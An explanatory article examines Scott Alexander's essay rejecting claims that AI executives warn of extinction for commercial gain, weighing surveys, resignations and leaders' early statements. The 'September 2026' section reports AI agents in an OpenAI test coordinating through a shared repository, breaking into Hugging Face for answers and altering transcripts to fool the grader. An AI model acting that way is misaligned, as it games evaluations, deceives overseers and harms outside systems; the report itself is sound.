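# Scott Alexander's "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot": the essay, the charges it answers and the evidence

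## What does the essay argue, and what prompted it?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* is an essay by the American blogger Scott Alexander, who published it on 15 October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thinks it is plainly mistaken to suspect the heads of the largest artificial intelligence companies of warning about human extinction for commercial gain. He wrote the essay five weeks after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and set off a political dispute in the United States over how seriously to take such warnings.

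*AI safety* means research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophe, including human extinction. Part of that research is *alignment*, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Warnings about existential risk from AI mostly concern *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and *recursive self-improvement*, a possible route to it in which AI systems build more capable successors. A *frontier company*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable models. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Regulatory capture* is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its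 largest firms, instead of the public. An *IPO*, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public.

### Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist who started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. He is one of the best-known authors in the rationalist community, a loose network that grew up around online writing about reasoning and the dangers of superintelligence. He also takes part in the movement he is defending. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development that has two versions, one of which ends with AI wiping out humanity. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before. The October essay cites Kokotajlo, Alexander's own collaborator, as one of the experts who quit a company to warn the public.

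His relations with the companies themselves have been cooler. *What just happened?*, an essay that faults the AI safety community for so rarely criticising AI companies, counts Alexander's objection to OpenAI among the few notable discussions of the matter before ChatGPT. He has also defended safety rules against the complaint that they would hand China the lead in AI. Strange Loop Canon's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarises his argument that such rules would add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model, while the United States has a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power.

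Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause in AI development, but he has argued against demanding that a worried company stop on its own while its rivals continue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized that argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, saying that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Alexander's position is close to Anthropic's justification for its own existence, so readers who distrust Anthropic have some reason to check his facts. Most of them are easy to check because they come from surveys, dated posts and published interviews.

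### September 2026

The September warnings drew on an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, recounts that the company's AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) began to communicate through a software repository that their isolated test environments shared. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they expected to find some of the test's answers there. They then altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader.

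On 28 July, staff of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down deliberately. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The phrase that became Amodei's slogan in September was therefore already more than six weeks old, and staff at competing companies had already signed the statement.

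Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a thread on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," anticipating the suspicion that Alexander would later write about. By his account, public statements understate the danger, because executives and senior researchers choose moderate wording for the press and admit to fear in private.

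Coxon also addressed the obvious objection that people who believed this would stop building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they felt obliged to build the technology first because they expected no other company to act responsibly.

The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says Coxon spent three years at "the lab", but the three years cover both companies. He had been at Anthropic for four months, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports from an interview he gave to Axios, and he left before any of his equity there had vested. In the same interview, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting. Kokotajlo said he had counselled Coxon before the resignation,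 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

That same Tuesday night, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Ian Bremmer's analysis for GZERO Media gives his estimate as around 10%, but Hubinger 's figure was a minimum. He rated the risk from present models as low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and no clear path to such a plan.

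None of this was new in substance. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a hostile account of the episode, traces the same warnings back through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and presents it as odd that a junior researcher's departure had such a large effect. Mint put the number of views of Coxon's post at more than 125 million. The pollster David Shor, whose figures thezvi relayed, found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the year before, although AI still ranked only 22nd among 39 issues.

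On Saturday 12 September the chief executive of Coxon's former employer called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents had acted like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a far smaller disaster than the one Hubinger had given a figure for, but Amodei expected the scale of possible damage to keep growing.

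Amodei used *pacing the frontier* to mean slowing frontier AI development, in coordination, so that safety work can keep up. He did not mean ending the training of new models, and he wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside the companies, then moved to agreements among companies and later among governments. He mentioned in passing that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

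Two of Amodei's rivals agreed with him at once. The same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that frontier AI development needed pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote that Amodei was right and reshared one of his own posts from 2023 to show how long he had been warning about AI.

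President Donald Trump disagreed. On 13 September, he told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. The next day he went further in a string of posts on his social network, Truth Social, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes a post in which he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. So did Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who took a call from Trump during a podcast interview that Monday and agreed that there was too much alarmism.

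In one of his posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, a question that bears directly on Alexander's essay. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, gives the full wording. Trump meant it as mockery, but it is a fair question with at least two possible answers. The leaders may be frightened enough to accept that risk, or the regulation they want would not ruin them and might ruin somebody else.

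### The suspicion

Many commentators preferred the second answer, or one like it. Later in September, in the report that the Los Angeles Times carried, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said the leading companies were using safety to justify barriers to entry in their sector. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons. Bremmer thought that presenting their models as all-powerful was good business for companies approaching an IPO. In October, The American Conservative asked who would benefit from Amodei's plan and answered that it would create a cartel of established firms.

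A cruder version of the accusation spread on social media. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described a group of accounts claiming that people who warn about AI were running a paid influence campaign. Some said its aim was to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups with their own money at stake were promoting this story. By late September, each camp was accusing the other of acting as a front for corporate interests.

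Some of the distrust came from people who share the fear of extinction. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to dissipate and redirect political will that had built up and could have produced something useful. He distrusted how the companies were using the danger, and that complaint would still apply even if Alexander were right about everything else.

### Three charges, three arguments

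Alexander sorts the suspicions into three kinds. The *marketing charge* is that companies warn of extinction to make their products and shares look more valuable, since an AI clever enough to kill all humans must also be clever enough to run a customer's business processes. The *distraction charge* is that they warn of extinction to draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as plagiarism and water use. The *capture charge*, which he considers the most popular, is that they want rules that shut out their rivals, on the theory that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with such a dangerous product.

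Alexander writes in the Astral Codex Ten essay that all of these stories are "clearly false", and that this debate, unlike many about AI, is not complicated or hard to resolve. He gives three arguments that they are false.

He argues first that experts with no tie to a big company are just as concerned as those with one. If a financial stake produced the fear, people without that stake should be less afraid. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. He also cites warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, and points to people such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, who left companies and kept warning.

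He also argues that interests the company leaders acquired in 2015 or 2021 cannot explain their warnings, because they gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote. He cites a 2013 strategy debate in which Amodei took part, a post Altman wrote ten months before OpenAI began, and remarks by Musk in 2014.

The remaining argument is that the alleged schemes would make no sense: "If these corporate plots were real, they would be incredibly dumb." Only that sentence on this point is Alexander's. The evidence in later sections about sales, share prices and lobbying comes from other people.

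Two of the three arguments concern whether the leaders believe what they say, so they count against all three charges. One compares insiders with outsiders, and the other compares the dates of the warnings with the dates of the companies. The third argument, that the plots would be dumb, concerns whether the warnings benefit the companies. The answer could differ between charges, because a warning could be worthless as advertising and still be useful in Congress, or the reverse.

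### Motives and truth

If all of Alexander's arguments succeed, they show that Amodei, Altman and Musk mean what they say about extinction, but not that they are right. Some of the companies' sharpest critics think the three men are sincere but mistaken. Two days after Coxon resigned, the media scholar David Karpf argued in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the alarm was not marketing hype, because the people raising it do believe it, but that their sincerity gives nobody else a reason to believe them. Karpf added that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community. If so, a long list of worried insiders may reflect one set of ideas repeated many times.

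The inference also fails in the other direction. A company that sells flood insurance gains from warnings about floods, but the warnings may still be true. Proof that a chief executive had exaggerated a danger to please investors would not establish how large the danger was.

Motives can also be mixed, which makes them harder to establish than the word "plot" implies. Bremmer sees both legitimate concern and financial self-interest in the companies' statements, and he thinks their leaders exaggerate, some strategically and some without noticing. Evidence that Amodei was worried in 2013 is a strong reason to doubt that he invented the worry to sell Claude. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that he is worried but, now that he runs a company that needs capital, chooses when to speak and which remedies to propose with the company in mind.

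Alexander argues elsewhere that AI is dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he responds one by one to the psychologist's reasons for doubting that AI is so dangerous. He answers the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing by saying that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that one will eventually surpass humans. This argument does not depend on the motives of the people who run the companies.

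## Are experts without a company stake as worried as those with one?

Alexander claims that researchers with no stake in an AI company are just as worried as company staff. His evidence is a large survey and a few well-known people who never joined a company or have left one. His survey figures look about right, but they describe researchers as a whole and don't compare those inside the companies with those outside. Few people have made that comparison, and the results only partly support his claim.

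### The survey of 1,580 researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016, led each time by Katja Grace. Alexander cites the 2024 edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues. According to Alexander, over half of them thought "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was at least 10% likely, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

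The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of a survey from December 2024, apparently the one behind Alexander's 10% figure. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more. A median of 10% means that at least half answered 10% or higher, as Alexander says. Hanania concluded from the spread that the field has no consensus for an outsider to defer to.

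AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the methods of its 2023 survey and says the other editions were very similar. That year AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six venues, and paid participants about $50. It received 2,778 responses and puts the response rate at 15%. For 2024 it mentions tens of thousands of people who did not respond, so that year's rate was probably below 10%.

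AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its question about extinction. The plainest, which Alexander quotes, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment. Another added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause either outcome. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the other two. A separate question put to every respondent asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as an example, and its median was also 5%.

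The means were much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the plain version, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports 14.4% for the 100-year version. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. Alexander's "over half" would have been at the very top of that range in 2023. He guesses that the numbers would be higher still today. That is plausible, but a rise over one year is weak evidence for it.

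Alexander quotes the full phrase about disempowerment, which covers more than extinction. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, but it sees some signs that the share is low. Several people wrote in about other dangers. The 72% is weaker evidence of fear, since a researcher who worries only about biased or unreliable software could also want more safety research.

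### Industry and academia

In 2023, AI Impacts compared answers from industry and academia to check whether people who recognised its name, and guessed that it would ask about extinction, were raising the estimates. It expected to find more such people in industry, and was not testing for corporate motives. Both groups gave medians of at least 5%.

This result bears more directly on Alexander's argument than any other in the series. It rules out industry researchers being alarmed while academics think the idea absurd. It still allows a moderate gap, because medians of 5% in one group and 15% in the other would both count as "at least 5%". Industry is also a much wider category than the frontier companies, and includes, for example, a bank's machine-learning researcher who publishes at these conferences but gains nothing when OpenAI's valuation goes up.

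A smaller study did find a gap. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI doing AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of the 25 counted it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than the frontier-company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Hubinger and Coxon both expect the danger to come from self-improving AI, so someone who doubts that this will happen has less reason to share their fear. On this point, outsiders do not seem to be "just as concerned".

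Twenty-five interviews cannot show why the two groups differ. Company researchers may have absorbed a belief that suits their employer. They may also know more, since they use models that outsiders have not seen. Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed expected companies or governments to keep their most advanced systems increasingly to themselves. Some researchers may also have been worried before they took the job. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they were worried about safety, and the company attracts people who share that worry, so finding that its staff were more worried than professors would not show that owning shares was the cause.

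A comparison over time partly avoids this difficulty. When AI Impacts first ran its survey in 2016, the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, the same as in 2023. OpenAI was only months old in 2016 and Anthropic did not exist, so company executives cannot have persuaded researchers of that number in order to sell chatbots. The two samples differ, because AI Impacts invited authors from only two venues in 2016 and used a larger and broader sample in 2023.

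More recent polls suggest that worry is common well beyond the frontier companies, although their questions are different. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far below human extinction. The experts held AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing the risks.

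The news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026, just before Alexander's essay appeared. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Most thought the main dangers would come from how people use AI and from its effects on society.

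### Who answered, and what they were asked

More than four in five of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If most of them thought the danger negligible, the true median could be far below 5%. AI Impacts has tried to show that this is unlikely. Its invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Women responded less often than men and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, which would push the overall figures up a little. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate pushed the figures down.

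The best of these checks uses AI Impacts' question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest, so committed safety researchers were probably no more than about a tenth of the sample. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so the headline number did not come from activists packing the survey. The check cannot rule out other differences between people who answer long questionnaires and people who ignore them.

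Selection can have a large effect when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the plain question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, three times the mean among researchers. The paper's explanations include the altered question, the two years that had passed, and the fact that people who attend an event about AI risk tend to be worried about AI.

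Question wording affects the answers at least as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the same 2023 survey, researchers' median date for machines able to do everything humans can differed by more than 69 years depending on how AI Impacts described the milestone. Estimates of extinction risk may be just as sensitive to wording. A forecasting study by Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those given when the researchers asked for a percentage. AI Impacts replies that the result is surprising and, to its knowledge, has appeared only once. It also doubts that people who mean one in a million would write 5% when they could write 0% or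 1%.

Answers also depend on whether the question mentions extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the way AI Impacts framed its questions promotes the idea they are supposed to measure. A British team avoided this problem by asking thousands of AI researchers open questions about their concerns and sorting the replies by hand. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, their worries were far more varied, immediate and social than the talk of extinction suggests. AI Impacts criticises what appears to be the same survey for its 4% response rate and for reporting no measures against non-response bias.

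The British and American results are compatible. Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending human control of the future and still write about disinformation when asked what worries them. The *FAQ* says that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about things other than extinction. The probability question is more useful for Alexander's purpose, because he needs to show only that people without a stake take the danger seriously. His figure doesn't show that most researchers worry about it a great deal or rank it above their other concerns.

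### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Alexander also names the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio had a tie to a major AI company. This became true of Hinton only in 2023, when he left Google after a decade there, as Alexander himself says, to warn people. Hinton therefore belongs with the other people who quit, and his is a strong case among them, because a scientist of his standing had little to gain from alarming the public about his own invention.

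Alexander quotes Hinton as putting the chance of destruction between 10% and 50%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10 to 20%. His latest figure is at the bottom of both ranges. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger had just published the same number for the same period, and Hinton's phrasing suggests that he was calling that number reasonable, not giving an estimate he had calculated himself.

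Bengio, a professor in Montreal, fits the description "unaffiliated" much better. Alexander misquotes him as saying that he "regretted his life's work". Bengio told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" over it, which is weaker than regret. He is clearly alarmed, though. That same year he spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were on the horizon.

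Yann LeCun disagrees with both of them and puts the risk below 0.01%. Alexander mentions this in brackets and adds that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun was just as dismissive when he was a salaried scientist at Meta, so it would be too quick to infer that his financial stake explains his view. That inference would also be awkward for Alexander, because if owning an AI company can distort LeCun's judgement, it can distort Amodei's too. LeCun's case counts against a simple form of the marketing and capture charges, because it shows that an AI founder can raise money without talking about extinction.

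### People who gave something up

Resignations ought to be better evidence than opinions, because they cost something. Alexander names Christiano, Kokotajlo and Coxon. The three made very different sacrifices.

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. He later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026, five years after leaving OpenAI, he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Alexander does not claim that Christiano forfeited any shares, so his case is better evidence that his concern lasted after he left than that he gave up money for it.

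Daniel Kokotajlo took the clearest risk. When he quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the demand that May, after the press had reported it, and told former staff that it would not take back their vested shares. Kokotajlo did not lose the equity, but what he expected when he refused is better evidence of his sincerity than the outcome. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

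Alexander writes that Coxon was also likely giving up millions of dollars. That is probably true of his future pay, but his Anthropic equity had not vested, so the shares he gave up were ones he would have earned only by staying. In November Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Since he had none from Anthropic, the shares presumably came from his time at OpenAI. If so, he still had a financial interest in one of the companies he was denouncing in September. The pledge would also be a larger sacrifice than the resignation, because it covers wealth he already has.

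Two people who had left Google DeepMind also spoke up in the same week. Alex Turner, who quit in June, agreed with Coxon and said that many researchers think the technology they work on could wipe out humanity. Jonathan Richard Schwarz said that he had left after seven years and turned down offers from the company's competitors, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

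Alexander says there are dozens more. But a list of people who left and gave warnings omits everyone who left and kept quiet, or left to start a rival company. Some who kept quiet may not be worried, and some may have signed an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused. Without a count of those who gave warnings and those who didn't, nobody can say whether leaving a company makes a person more or less likely to raise the alarm. Former employees can also acquire new interests. Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, and its work would matter less if the danger receded. This gives him a real stake, though a nonprofit director's salary is worth much less than shares in OpenAI.

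Individuals' published estimates do not closely correspond to where they work. Current company staff appear at both ends of the range of worried people. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two high estimates from September, and the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's.

| Person | Tie to an AI company | Estimate | Source |
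| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus Williams | Works at OpenAI | 70% within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | More than 10% within ten years | L.A. Times |
| Dario Amodei | Heads Anthropic | 10–25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
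| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50%, no time limit given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% | Alexander's essay |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10% within ten years is "not unreasonable" | International Business Times |
| Yoshua Bengio | University professor | 20% chance of catastrophe (in 2023) | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
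| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founded a research nonprofit | Above 95% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Yann LeCun | Runs his own AI company | Below 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

These nine people are not a representative sample. Journalists ask for estimates from people who are likely to give striking ones, and the nine are not all estimating the same event over the same period. Still, if fear came from having a stake in a frontier company, Amodei should not be so much less afraid than Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, who have no company to promote.

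### Shared friends and shared money

Worried outsiders can corroborate worried insiders only if they reached their views separately, and many of the people Alexander names did not. Christiano and Amodei worked together on OpenAI's small safety team in 2017. Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, and he advised Coxon before the resignation. The accounts Johnston described alleged a paid influence campaign. Advice from a sympathiser is very different from that, but it means Coxon's and Kokotajlo's warnings are not independent. Karpf's point that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the same community applies to all of these people.

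Many of these experts also depend on money from the same source. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has also invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, whose survey is Alexander's main evidence. Scientific American discussed that survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly taken up AI as a cause. Outsiders are entitled to ask about the conflict of interest when an investor in a frontier AI company also funds research on whether frontier AI might kill everyone.

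AI Impacts has answered the charge that it shapes the survey to please its funders. It says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to flatter anyone. It adds that much of the money goes to the respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a donor. AI Impacts has an interest in defending itself, so the survey's design is a better defence than these assurances. It invites everyone it can reach at the chosen venues and publishes its questions.

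It is also unclear whether the conflict of interest would lead people to overstate or understate the danger. Alarm might help Anthropic, and so Moskovitz, if it led to rules that only large companies could meet, but it would hurt both if it led to a ban. Some critics within the AI safety community complain that Open Philanthropy is too reluctant to fund people who want to stop the companies, partly because its staff have friends at Anthropic. If they are right, its money makes outsiders less critical of the companies and does little to explain why they are afraid. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, have mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants to limit conflicts of interest.

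Shared assumptions are a harder problem than shared money, and they can have a large effect on polls taken inside the community. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people who were coming. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* called the exercise an echo chamber, writing that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a set of ideas, given them memos by leading advocates of those ideas, polled them and then announced that the experts agreed. That is a fair criticism of the poll, and it would apply equally to a list of worried people if Alexander had drawn it only from his own circle.

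His list is somewhat broader than that. Hinton and Bengio made their careers in neural networks long before an AI safety community existed, and they came to its conclusions late. Its arguments may well have persuaded them, but that is different from having grown up with its assumptions or needing its grants. The broad survey is even further removed from the community. Its median of 5 to 10% is well below the 25% at the summit, as you'd expect if membership raises people's estimates, but far above LeCun's figure.

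The survey respondents least likely to have absorbed the community's views are those who had barely thought about superintelligence, so their 5% is closer to a first impression than to a considered forecast. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, but they are also the most likely to have read the community's arguments. AI Impacts calls the figures rough estimates and sees their value in disproving the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

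## Did the company leaders hold these fears before they had companies?

Alexander's second argument is about dates. He says the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before any of them ran an AI company, and when many had never worked in AI. Nobody can have invented a danger in 2014 to promote a chatbot that went on sale years later. Most of his dates are right, but Amodei's early warnings weren't exactly the same as his later ones, and Alexander makes Altman and Musk sound more disinterested than they were.

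Private writing is usually a better test of sincerity than a blog post, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made a lot of it public. Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and others. He left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity to get rich. In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury found that he had waited too long to sue and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether the founders had meant what they said. The judge had not wanted AI's dangers debated in her courtroom at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Many of the founders' messages are in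 the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and in The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

### Dario Amodei

On 27 October 2013, Amodei and four other people discussed the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, with no job in technology and no product to sell. MIRI (2014) published a summary and an edited 62-page transcript the following January. Alexander presents the conversation as the start of Amodei's concern about AI destroying humanity.

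But Amodei attended as a critic. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. In the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei spends much of his time doubting that AI would be as dangerous as Yudkowsky thought.

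Amodei doubted that an AI built from parts like the image-recognition systems of the day would necessarily be dangerous, even though nobody fully understood how those systems worked. He also suspected that safety and competence went together to some extent. An AI with a badly mistaken picture of the world might break down before it could threaten anyone, so he expected many AIs that could in principle end the world to fail first. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can work without being safe, even though it has to work to be safe.

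Amodei and Yudkowsky disagreed about one of Yudkowsky's examples. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce smiles, and at first it can only do this by pleasing people. Programmers test it thousands of times and find that it always makes people happy. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything in smiling faces. Amodei thought such a machine would be very strangely built, because it would understand in detail what makes people smile and yet have an absurdly brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly. The programmers would have misunderstood the AI, because they had only a record of its good behaviour under earlier conditions. In MIRI's summary, Amodei and Steinhardt call this class of failure implausible.

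Amodei put much of his hope in transparency. He expected that engineers could make an AI print its plans and predictions, so that people could reject a plan that ended badly. Yudkowsky feared that the explanations would be too long and too alien to follow. Amodei was also more optimistic about politics. He thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, and he mentioned NASA's work on asteroids and a time when, he believed, the US military research agency DARPA had declined to fund synthetic biology because of the risks.

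Amodei did accept part of the case for fear. He agreed that a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal would lead it to turn the whole world into paperclips, was logically possible, and even that in some mathematical sense most possible AIs would be like that. Yudkowsky doubted that he could persuade most AI researchers of even that much. But Amodei did not say that AI was likely to destroy humanity, and he left open whether AI safety was worth studying as a separate field.

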